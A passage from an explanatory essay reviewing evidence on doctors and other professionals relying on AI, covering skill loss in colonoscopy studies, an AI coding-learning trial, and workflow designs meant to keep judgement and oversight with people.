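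The simplest alternative explanation for this pattern is that AI helps on tasks it is good at. In a study of consultants that the same paper cites, those using AI completed 12.2 per cent more tasks and worked 25.1 per cent faster when the work was within its abilities, but were correct 19 percentage points less often on a task just outside them. This can't fully explain the pattern, since GPT-4 was very good at Goh and colleagues' cases and the doctors still gained almost nothing. Another possible explanation is that the screening trials were far larger than the diagnostic ones, which makes a modest benefit much easier to detect. Cusacovich and colleagues' doctors did gain from diagnostic suggestions, perhaps because the assistant also proposed questions to ask patients, which are an easy way to check.

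A proper test would give similar doctors the same advice with the same error rate and vary only how much work it takes to verify. None of these studies did that. The hypothesis is still the most useful one available, because a hospital can find out before it buys a system what a doctor would have to do to discover that an output is wrong.

When an AI is right 99 times in 100, a doctor who checks every answer will find an error about once in a hundred checks, at best. If each check takes as long as doing the work herself, the AI saves her no time. Even a conscientious, well-trained doctor will start to skip checks when she is busy, and she will usually be right to do so.

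### If the AI is better, should experts just follow it?

If an AI is more accurate than the expert, and she can't tell its good answers from its bad ones, she will do best by following it every time. The doctors in Goh and colleagues' study would have scored higher on those cases by submitting GPT-4's answers. In the earlier example of 1,000 scans, the radiologist caught 20 of the AI's mistakes but left 125 patients with a wrong answer, 25 more than the 100 left by the software alone. An expert who overrides a more accurate system to preserve her independence exposes patients to these extra errors.

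Medicine already accepts AI replacing an expert's decision in some areas. Sánchez describes a trial in 900 people with diabetes of a system that screens for eye damage without a specialist reading the images. It caught 87.2 per cent of cases and correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of people without the damage, which met the targets set in advance for the US regulator. Few people would insist that an eye doctor approve every result just to preserve her professional judgement.

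But someone has to test whether the AI is better at this task and for these patients, rather than rely on its reputation. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it across 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Doctors hadn't noticed, and could hardly have been expected to, because they saw the alerts one patient at a time.

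An AI can also accurately predict the wrong thing. Sánchez describes an audit of a commercial program that selected patients for extra care by predicting how much their care would cost. It predicted costs well, but less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so many Black patients were left out. In a simulation, selecting patients by illness instead raised the share of Black patients among those chosen from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. A doctor who compared the program's predictions with actual spending would have found nothing wrong, because the fault was in using cost to measure patients' need for care.

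Experts therefore have strong reason to follow AI advice when the question has a right answer, someone has tested the AI's accuracy on similar patients, and the answer is what the patient needs to know. The size of the 78-year-old man's tumour could meet those conditions, but the choice of his treatment can't, because no one can measure how often an AI is right about whether a man would rather risk his cancer coming back than live with a stoma.

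Even with the tumour, deciding to rely on the AI is different from drifting into it. A hospital that has tested the software on its own patients and found it more accurate than its radiologists has exercised judgement, even if nobody then re-measures each tumour. A named person can explain why the hospital uses the software's figure and what evidence would change that policy. The surgeon in the four-minute meeting couldn't do either for the recommendation she signed. The hospital would still need to ask how well its radiologists could measure a tumour if the system failed.

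## Do professionals lose skills, or fail to gain them, when they work with AI?

If the measuring software fails on the morning of the meeting, the radiologist has to measure the 78-year-old man's tumour herself. She may be out of practice from relying on the software (deskilling), and a younger colleague who has always had it may never have learned to measure well (never-skilling). One person can face both risks. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that a professional who starts using an unfamiliar programming library is a learner again in that area, whatever her experience elsewhere.

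Researchers can detect deskilling, the loss of a skill, by comparing someone's unassisted performance before and after a period of using AI. This comparison can't detect never-skilling, the failure to gain a skill, because someone who never had the skill shows no decline. To detect never-skilling, researchers have to compare people who learned with AI to similar people who learned without it.

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a survey of US health workers in which 77 per cent of physicians and 70 per cent of nurses worried about losing skills. Measurements of skill loss are much rarer, and most come from colonoscopy, where a hospital can switch the AI software off and count how often doctors still find adenomas.

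### A fall in detection at four Polish centres

In late 2021, four endoscopy centres in Poland installed AI software for detecting adenomas. As part of a randomised trial, it came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the software was installed with those from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged about 28 years' experience.

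Before the AI software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4 per cent among 648 patients they examined without AI. That is a fall of 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. Taken at face value, the doctors missed an adenoma in about one patient in 17 that they would have found a few months earlier.

The speed of the decline is a reason to doubt that the doctors had lost a skill, although Lenharo presents the study as showing how quickly AI can erode human abilities. People seldom lose in three months a skill they have practised for 28 years and still use every week. The doctors did 648 unassisted colonoscopies in the later period, compared with 795 in the earlier one, so they were still getting most of their usual practice.

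A change in how carefully the doctors looked is more plausible. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without it, and they cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was on. A doctor who has learned to wait for a box on the screen might keep waiting when the software is off. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose "skill reallocation" in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the Polish paper. They suggest that doctors practise less at whatever the tool does reliably and turn their attention to other work, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. A missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient under either explanation, but a hospital could probably correct a habit of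 attention faster than it could retrain a doctor.

### What else changed that winter?

In a before-and-after study, the effect of anything else that changed at the same time can look like an effect of AI. On 1 January 2022, a few weeks after the software arrived, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme for most of the year. The centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. If the extra patients were less likely to have adenomas, the detection rate would have fallen even if the doctors worked as before.

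After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, the fall in detection remained, with an odds ratio of 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). An odds ratio below 1 means that detection had become less likely. The reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of patients, and the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they couldn't fully account for either.

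The results from days with AI add to the doubt. With the software on, the same doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, also below the original 28.4 per cent, though that gap could be due to chance. In randomised trials elsewhere, such software raised detection by about 8 points on average. A change in patients would lower the rate on both kinds of day. So would less careful searching by the doctors every day, if the software caught only part of what they missed. Comparable centres working without AI through the same winter would have helped to separate these explanations, but the study had none.

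Much of the fall came from a few people. Detection fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent among the five women, and from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent among the fourteen men. By a rough calculation, the women did about a quarter of the later unassisted colonoscopies but accounted for two-thirds of the shortfall. This is no reason to think that women are more prone to deskilling, because they started from a much higher rate, and people who have had an unusually good run tend to drop back towards their average. That tendency can explain why the best results fell furthest, but not why the overall rate fell, unless the whole group had been lucky in the first period.

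The doctors found as many advanced adenomas after the software was introduced as before (about 6 per 100 colonoscopies). These are the adenomas most likely to turn into cancer. Critics cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* find this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. But a lapse in attention might mainly cause doctors to miss small growths, because large ones are harder to overlook.

If the fall is real, AI may also have helped less than some trials suggest. Budzyń and colleagues point out that when doctors in a trial work both with and without AI, poorer unassisted work makes the software look better than it is. Some of the measured benefit would then come from the software making up for a weakness it had caused.

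### Norwegian doctors after the software had gone

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori worked on both this study and the Polish one.

Pedersen and colleagues counted the colonoscopies in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. They classed doctors who had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies as experienced.

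| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

Neither group's unassisted detection changed reliably, and Pedersen and colleagues conclude that the doctors had neither lost nor gained skill. This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, an odds ratio of 0.76 would mean a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the six experienced doctors found polyps less often afterwards, and three found them more often.

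The inexperienced doctors seem to have found more polyps while they had AI but kept none of the gain, according to an odds ratio of 1.03 that allows for differences in who did the colonoscopies. Their overall detection rate rose from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent between the first and last phases, mostly because the three doctors with the lowest starting rates did only 56 of the group's 476 colonoscopies in the last phase.

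These results don't show whether AI held the doctors back. Their colonoscopies in the last phase came an average of 17 months after those in the first, but the practice in between had not made them reliably better at finding polyps unaided. That could be a sign of never-skilling. But Pedersen and colleagues also cite a study in which trainees' detection stayed level after their first 300 colonoscopies. Finding out would require a comparison with trainees who had never used AI.

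### Why might the two studies disagree?

The Polish doctors kept switching between working with and without AI, while the Norwegians used it for a period and then stopped. Doctors who expect to have the software back the next day might search less carefully without it, but they have good reason to search carefully again once they know it is gone. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may last only until the AI is removed. If so, the Polish result is more relevant to hospitals that have the software only in some rooms or on some days.

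Neither study quite matches the radiologist's situation, because she has used the software daily and then loses it without warning. The first few colonoscopies after the Norwegian doctors stopped using AI would be the most informative for her case, but the study averaged each doctor's results over a whole phase, usually 100 colonoscopies or more, so a brief dip at the start would hardly show.

The studies also measured detection differently. Budzyń and colleagues counted patients with laboratory-confirmed adenomas of any size, while Pedersen and colleagues left out anything under 5 millimetres and relied on the doctors' own estimates of size. If the adenomas that the Polish doctors stopped noticing were mostly tiny, both results could be right, because the Norwegian measure would have missed a similar change. That explanation would also fit the unchanged number of advanced adenomas in Poland.

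The experienced Norwegians are also a weak test of dependence because the AI didn't help them. They found polyps in 26.7 per cent of patients with it, slightly less often than before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that experienced doctors may have been less enthusiastic about the tool, and some of the 13 found its sound signal disturbing. People who ignore a tool are unlikely to come to depend on it. But in a Danish trial of the same device, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, experts found adenomas in 59.9 per cent of patients with it and 47.3 per cent without, a reliable gain that less experienced doctors didn't show.

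Any loss of skill would be in the doctors, and although both studies include many patients, one has only 19 doctors and the other 13. Two or three doctors who performed poorly for a while, or who strongly disliked the software, could noticeably change the result.

### Three years at a Japanese hospital

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied more doctors over a longer period. A Japanese hospital put the detection software in half of its endoscopy rooms, and the researchers compared 4,712 matched colonoscopies from rooms with and without it between 2021 and 2023. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 endoscopists took part. Their detection without AI did not decline. It kept improving among those who had found adenomas in at least a quarter of patients before the software was introduced, and stayed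 about the same among the others.

As in Poland, AI was available for some patients and not others, so this result counts against the idea that such an arrangement always weakens unassisted work. Over three years, however, doctors can improve through ordinary practice, and that could hide a loss caused by AI. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the study reassuring but notes that it covered a single hospital and that the team included developers of the software. (The editorial also says the Polish decline was worst among less experienced doctors, although every doctor in that study was highly experienced.)

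A steady detection rate can also hide a change in what doctors find. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese results, reports that doctors found larger adenomas more often without AI, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. The letter suggests that the software draws attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. That would be a serious problem, but one that occurs while doctors are using the AI. An invasive cancer is usually much harder to overlook than a small polyp, however, so a difference this large may also mean that sicker patients were examined in the rooms without AI, despite the matching.

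The colonoscopy studies give hospitals reason to suspect that unassisted work may get worse while AI is in regular use, but they don't establish that AI causes a lasting loss of skill.

### Engineers learning a new tool

Never-skilling is easier to test in an experiment, because researchers can have some people learn something new with AI and others learn it without. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports such an experiment with 52 software engineers, most of them junior. All had used the programming language Python at least weekly for over a year, but they didn't know Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several operations at once. They had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, using written instructions and some starter code. Half also had an AI assistant that could see their code and would write the correct solution if asked. Everyone then took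 a quiz without AI.

The engineers who had used AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, and the others averaged 67 per cent. The gap was widest on debugging, or finding out why code fails. The AI users finished the task only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of them had spent as long as 11 minutes writing queries to the assistant.

Anthropic, the AI company that ran the trial, suspects that the engineers without AI learned from their own errors. They made more errors than the engineers with AI, including more that involved Trio's central ideas, and had to fix them alone. The result resembles the one from Turkish mathematics classes, but these learners were working professionals studying the kind of material they might need at work.

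The researchers also watched screen recordings and grouped the engineers by how they had used the assistant.

| How they used the AI | Engineers | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
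| Began with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% |

The twelve engineers in the top three rows averaged about 69 per cent, almost the same as those who had no AI. Using the assistant to understand the work seems to have done no harm, but there is little sign that it taught them more than working without it would have. The 86 per cent figure comes from only two people.

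The bottom row is the most relevant to displacement, because these engineers went on writing code but left the checking to the AI. They learned the least and were the slowest. They may have been struggling from the start, which would explain why they kept asking for help. The engineers chose how to use the assistant, so the table can't show that any way of working caused better scores.

Anthropic fellows wrote the paper, according to ITPro's *Not a shortcut to competence*, and the company sells Claude, an AI assistant that writes code. Anthropic had little commercial reason to want this result, though it uses the result to recommend its own products' learning modes. The trial's short duration is a bigger limitation. The quiz came straight after the task, so it measured what engineers had picked up in one session. An engineer who delegated everything that day might learn Trio over the following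 month, or might keep delegating and never learn it.

Developers often describe AI as a way to learn. For *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri (2026) asked 331 developers at Microsoft what AI lets them do that they couldn't do before. Some said they had learned new skills with it, and about 37 per cent of the answers concerned work previously beyond their reach. This is consistent with the trial, because a developer can do such work with AI and still be unable to do it alone. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist whom Lenharo interviewed, calls this "borrowing skills from the AI".

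When Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, less experienced users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, worked faster and wrote better code, while experienced users became slightly slower at routine tasks. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) summarises these results, which come from a study of 36,000 users by Kreitmeir and Raschky. If the less experienced users had already lost skills, they should have done worse without ChatGPT. They probably improved because they had been using it badly. But they had had it for only a few months, which is too short a time to show much about gradual skill loss.

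### Accountants and pilots

Some professionals have used older kinds of automation for much longer. In 2018, Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues published a study of accountants who had relied on an automated, non-AI system for more than a decade. Lenharo reports that when the accountants lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This is a much clearer case of deskilling than the Polish one. The accountants had no reason to practise tasks the system had done for years, whereas the Polish doctors kept doing unassisted colonoscopies throughout. A study of one group of accountants can't show how soon the forgetting began, but it suggests that relying on reassuring results from studies that last a few months is risky.

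Research on pilots suggests that some skills fade faster than others. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites work by Casner and colleagues (2014) in which automation left pilots' manual flying skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. But in a reply to letters about the Polish study, Budzyń and two co-authors cite another study in which heavy automation had weakened manual flying skills too.

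If Casner and colleagues' pattern holds in medicine, a radiologist might still trace the edge of a tumour well but be slower to realise that the software had measured the wrong thing. Tests of manual skill alone would miss this problem. The colonoscopy studies have a similar limitation, because they record whether a doctor found a growth but do not measure how well she would have recognised that the software was failing.

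### Which skills are worth keeping?

Losing a skill can be acceptable if people gain a better tool. Van de Sande and colleagues compare AI in medicine to calculators and autopilots, which people trust even though they do work that used to require skill. Using a tool also doesn't always weaken the skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. The paper hypothesizes that generative AI might be different because people who use a calculator still compose their own thoughts.

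Van de Sande and colleagues would keep the abilities people need when automation is "absent, degraded, or misleading". How much people need to be able to work without automation depends partly on whether the work can wait. The specialists could postpone their meeting by a few days if the measuring software were down, but a pilot in flight or a doctor halfway through a colonoscopy couldn't wait.

Whether patients benefit overall also depends on how often doctors work without the AI. Suppose software raises adenoma detection by 8 percentage points when it is on, and doctors who are used to it do 6 points worse than before when it is off. If it is off for 20 of every 100 patients, doctors find adenomas in about 6 more of the other 80 and miss them in about one more of the 20, so patients gain overall. But if the trials behind the 8-point figure compared AI with doctors whose unassisted detection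 had already fallen by 6 points, the real gain over the original standard is only 2 points. Doctors then find adenomas in fewer than two extra patients and still miss them in about one more, so there is almost no overall benefit.

Misleading output is a harder problem than an outage because nobody knows when it is happening. Professionals therefore need to be able to detect it at all times, but reliable software gives them few chances to practise. The AI also makes it seem unnecessary to search for what it failed to mark.

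One response is that people could stop doing the work and keep only the ability to check it. Anthropic expects that engineers will need to remember the exact wording of commands less, and to read code, debug it and understand how it should fit together more. Some checking requires much less skill than the task itself. A doctor can see that a tumour measurement of 40 centimetres is wrong without being able to measure tumours to the millimetre. But people may have to do the work themselves to learn how to check it. In the Trio experiment, the engineers who wrote code by hand did best on debugging, so writing some code unaided may be worthwhile training even for people who will later mostly review an AI's code.

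A hospital might not need every doctor to keep every skill. If two radiologists can still measure tumours accurately by hand, they can take over when the software is unavailable and test its replacement. But every specialist at the meeting must be able to weigh a longer life against living with a stoma to challenge the others' reasoning.

Never-skilling is the more serious danger in the long run because the people who already have the skills will retire. Rinta-Kahila expects AI to take over basic tasks that people used to do early in their careers, and he warns that the next generation of programmers may not understand the foundations of coding. If the same happened in radiology, the hospital could rely on its two experts only until they retired, and would need to train their successors before then.

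## Which ways of working keep goals and monitoring with people?

The specialists will keep their ability to weigh a longer life against a stoma only if they continue to practise it, and they have little reason to when a recommendation is already on the screen. Telling them to be careful is unlikely to be enough, since physicians with 20 hours of training in assessing AI output still followed bad advice. A hospital can more easily control when the specialists see the AI's output, what that output contains, and what they must write down before acting on it.

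### Answering before the AI does

The simplest change is to have people record their own answer before they see the AI's. A doctor who does this only has to notice that the two answers differ, rather than sense from the AI's answer alone that something is wrong with it.

Suppose a professional working alone gets 80 per cent of yes-or-no cases right, the AI gets 90 per cent right, and their mistakes are unrelated. Over 1,000 cases, they agree on 740 and are both right in 720 of those. They disagree on the other 260, which include 80 of the AI's 100 mistakes. The AI is right in the remaining 180, so she still has to work out who is right each time they disagree, but she knows which cases to check.

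The method becomes less useful as the AI improves. If the AI is right 99 per cent of the time, the doctor and the AI disagree on 206 cases, and the AI is wrong in only 8 of them. Doctors and AI also tend to get the same hard cases wrong, so the method would probably catch fewer than 8 errors. A hospital could reasonably skip it when measuring tumours, but not when choosing between surgery and radiotherapy.

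*From tool to teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test of whether doctors should answer before or after seeing the AI's analysis. In this trial, 70 US doctors, almost all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had prompted to act as a collaborator. One group of 43 doctors wrote their answers first and then pasted them into the system along with the case. The other 27 doctors saw the AI's analysis before answering. Both groups could then see a summary of where doctor and AI agreed and disagreed, with a critique of each diagnosis.

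| | AI first | Doctor first |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |
| Doctors who asked the AI nothing further | 11% | 33% |
| Cases where the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses | 3% | 48% |

The 3-point difference in scores could easily be due to chance, and the trial was too small to reliably detect a gap of less than about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (plausible range 1.1 to 16).

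The trial was better suited to measuring the drawbacks of answering first than the benefits, which limits what its seemingly unfavourable result shows. GPT-4 alone scored 87 per cent, so taking more of its advice would tend to raise doctors' scores. Answering first should help when the AI is wrong, but the researchers didn't plant any errors.

The doctors who answered first also left a record of what they thought without the AI. Their answers scored an average of 75 per cent before they saw its analysis and 82 per cent afterwards. On the final diagnosis and next steps, their scores rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The doctors who saw the AI's analysis first had never written down their own ideas, so nobody could tell whether they had given up good ideas for worse ones.

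The last row of the table shows that the system's list often matched the doctor's answers, even though the system had instructions to ignore them while producing its own. This comes from a later analysis of only 58 cases, but it suggests that a language model's second opinion may partly repeat the doctor's. The obvious remedy, which the trial didn't test, is to withhold the doctor's answer from the software until it has produced its own.

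### Making people pause

Answering first is one of several designs, known as cognitive forcing, that interrupt people before they can accept a suggestion. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos compared three of them in *To Trust or to Think*. People had to give their own answer first, wait for the AI's suggestion to appear, or click to see it. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw a suggestion and an explanation straight away. But they tended to dislike the designs that worked best, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy thinking hard. The task was swapping ingredients to make meals healthier, so the experiment is weak evidence about how experts would respond.

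*Who Goes First?* by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) reports a later experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, so they overrode more of its wrong advice but also followed less of its right advice.

When an AI is right 90 per cent of the time, helping people catch more of its bad advice is usually not worthwhile if they also follow less of its good advice. A one-point drop in the percentage of good advice they follow cancels out a nine-point rise in the percentage of bad advice they catch.

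People also need to know enough to use a pause well. Sánchez points out that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic errors about as much as biased thinking does, and that attempts to correct bias alone have had inconsistent results. Thirty seconds of silence may help a surgeon recall a similar patient who struggled after the operation, but it can't do the same for a junior doctor who has never seen such a patient.

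### Evidence without a recommendation

Tim Miller, a computer scientist (not the Miller whose account of group tasks appears earlier), proposed in 2023 that an AI should often make no recommendation. In his approach, called evaluative AI, a person names an option and the software sets out the evidence for and against it. The oncologist could enter radiotherapy, see what in the man's scans and records counts for and against it, and then do the same for surgery. Because the software doesn't recommend a treatment, she can't pass on a recommendation without forming a view herself.

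Thao Le, Miller and two colleagues tested the idea in *Towards the New XAI* (2024). People who received evidence for and against their options decided more accurately than people who received a recommendation. They also relied on the AI less overall, and were slightly more likely not to rely on it when it would have helped. The experiments used tasks far simpler than choosing a cancer treatment. Everett and colleagues' system gave doctors similar critiques of each diagnosis, but both groups in their trial received the critiques along with the AI's own ranked list, so the trial can't show what the critiques contributed.

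Two weaknesses seem likely in practice. Reading evidence takes longer than reading a verdict, so a busy team may just count the points on each side. A list with six points for surgery and one against is effectively a recommendation. The choice of evidence can also determine the team's goal. If every item concerns survival, the specialists may weigh the items carefully but never discuss the stoma.

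### An AI that checks what the doctor has written

Alternatively, clinicians can work as usual and have the AI look for mistakes afterwards. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied such a system at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, see most of the patients there.

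The tool, AI Consult, ran on GPT-4o. It gave feedback throughout the visit, reviewing everything written so far each time the clinician finished a main part of the electronic record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription. A green tick meant it had found no problem, and a yellow bell marked advice that the clinician could open or ignore. A red alert filled the screen until she acknowledged it, but she could then continue without changing anything.

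Penda needed several attempts to get the timing right. An earlier version gave advice only when clinicians clicked a button, which they did in about 60 per cent of visits. The designers then tried running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back.

Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits, and a panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 of them without knowing who had used AI. The table shows how much less often clinicians with the tool made errors, relative to those without it, with plausible ranges in brackets.

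| Type of error | First month | Following seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 17% (5 to 27) | 32% (22 to 41) |
| Choosing tests | 14% (3 to 24) | 10% (1 to 19) |
| Diagnosis | 6% (−6 to 17) | 16% (7 to 24) |
| Treatment | 4% (−3 to 11) | 13% (7 to 18) |

The published figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57 to 50 per cent of visits in the later period. This is a worthwhile gain, equal to one visit in 14, but the raters still found errors in half of the treatment plans.

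Management probably explains much of the improvement after the first month. At first, clinicians with the tool left nearly as many red alerts unresolved as the others would have. Penda then made the software faster, had respected colleagues coach the users, and told each user how they ranked at acting on alerts. The share of users' visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20 per cent, while the equivalent share for the other clinicians stayed at 40 per cent. Because the users received both coaching and software, the study can't separate their effects.

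Users also began to trigger fewer alerts. The share of visits in which the tool's first check of any section was red fell from 45 to 35 per cent, with no such fall among the other clinicians. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that the tool taught people to avoid common mistakes, which would be the opposite of deskilling. They may be right, but the clinicians could also have learned how to write notes that avoided red alerts. Nobody switched the tool off to test which explanation was correct.

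OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who rated the notes. All but one of the authors worked for OpenAI or Penda. The raters judged only the written record, so fuller notes could have looked like better care. Pairs of raters also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8 per cent of those whose clinician had the tool weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

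Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), a team led from the Kenya Medical Research Institute that included some Penda staff, later ran a more demanding trial of the tool, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and counted patients whose treatment failed within 14 days. The failure rate was 2.2 per cent with the tool and 2.0 per cent without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the result was compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Experts again rated diagnoses and treatment plans higher when clinicians had the tool. The tool clearly improves what clinicians write down, but any benefit to patients over two weeks is probably modest.

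The tool checks every main section of the notes and shows a green tick when it finds nothing, although OpenAI describes it as a safety net that activates only when there might be an error. Penda added the tick because clinicians were waiting to see whether an alert would appear. Physicians who rated the notes still found a treatment error in 34 per cent of visits where the last treatment check was green, and a diagnostic error in 21 per cent of visits where the last diagnosis check was green. A clinician who takes the tick as clearance has handed the checking to the tool, even if she wrote the whole plan herself.

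Penda's clinical team set the tool's aim by choosing the guidelines it applied and deciding which problems should trigger a red alert. For example, they relaxed its history-taking requirements because meeting them would have changed how the clinics worked too drastically. Control of the standard therefore stayed with people, but with the clinical team rather than those in the consulting room.

### Does a group resist the AI better than one person?

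Three specialists may not be safer than one, even though any of them can object. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared groups and individuals who all used an AI to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The groups relied on the AI more, whether it was right or wrong, but they were more confident when they overturned a wrong recommendation. Their decisions were also fairer on one measure, how similar accuracy was across different groups of defendants, and they were more willing to credit the AI for correct decisions.

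Groups may rely on an AI because its answer is the easiest one to agree on. Anyone who argues against it also has to argue against each colleague who has already accepted it. This explanation is only a guess, but it is a reason to collect members' views before they hear each other or the AI.

Professional teams can also keep a tool in use. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with an algorithm in child protection, couldn't compare teams with individuals, so it used daily variation in team size. Larger teams showed no detectable gain in efficiency, but the algorithm improved fairness more in them. Observations of the teams' discussions suggested that colleagues reinforced each other's use of the tool, which helped sustain its benefits, though the same reinforcement could equally keep a bad tool in use.

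A traditional way to keep a group from agreeing too easily is to appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the favoured option. According to research reviewed in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), this encourages discussion, but the objections lack authenticity and the advocate risks losing the group's acceptance. An AI doesn't face that social risk, but its objections are no more authentic.

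Chiang, Lu and colleagues, in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), tested four versions of a devil's advocate, which argued against either the AI's recommendation or the majority's opinion, with or without the ability to reply to the group. The versions that argued against the recommendation showed signs of helping groups rely on the AI more appropriately, and people generally didn't find the work much harder. This suggests aiming the criticism at the AI's answer, since a group that has adopted a wrong recommendation may need help to question its source.

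Newer work looks at groups with unequal power. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, groups of three senior members and one junior were more satisfied with the process and the outcome when an AI raised counterarguments, but this doesn't show that they decided better. In *Voice for the Voiceless*, from the same line of research, the juniors' experience depended heavily on the role the AI played, while the seniors' hardly changed. The paper also describes a trade-off between anonymity and recognition. For example, a junior doctor who can object anonymously avoids annoying the surgeon, but she gets no credit for a good point, and nobody can ask her to explain it.

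If an AI always supplies the objections, the group gets used to answering criticism and may stop producing its own. Researchers had the same worry about alerts for students.

### What does the extra effort cost?

All these arrangements either add work or hold back help, which could harm patients if the AI is good. The evidence on time is mixed. Doctors who answered first in Everett and colleagues' trial took 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance. After the researchers excluded six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and was probably real. If that held at a hospital meeting about 20 patients, it would add about half an hour.

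All six of those doctors were in the group that had to answer first, so about one in seven of that group skipped part of the procedure. They did so in a one-hour session with a researcher present, and a larger share would probably do so on a busy afternoon in a hospital.

Other results are less discouraging. In Agweyu and colleagues' trial, the median consultation lasted 11 minutes with or without the checking tool. Some of the extra time also comes from using an AI at all. Mitchell (2025), in *Better Together*, a hospital press release unconnected with the child-protection study, describes a trial in which doctors with a chatbot spent longer on each case, even without a forced pause, and made safer decisions. Annoyance isn't inevitable either, since 95 per cent of the doctors who had to answer first in Everett and colleagues' trial said they would use the system in their daily work. But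 they had volunteered for a study of AI and were probably keener on it than most doctors.

Rejecting good advice is the more serious problem. Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 of the red alerts, and they judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92 per cent of cases. Clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5 per cent, partly in 57.3 per cent and not at all in 23.2 per cent. The experts thought the clinicians' response was justified in just 28 per cent.

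Those clinicians had already written down a decision when the alert arrived, and perhaps explained it to the patient, which may have made them less willing to change it. The trial can't confirm this, because nobody received the same advice before deciding. Doctors can also miss good advice when it is easy to get, as they did in Goh and colleagues' study, where they could consult GPT-4 whenever they liked. Penda had earlier halved the number of unresolved alerts, which suggests that coaching can get clinicians to use some of the advice they would otherwise ignore, although praising people for following alerts could also teach them to follow bad ones.

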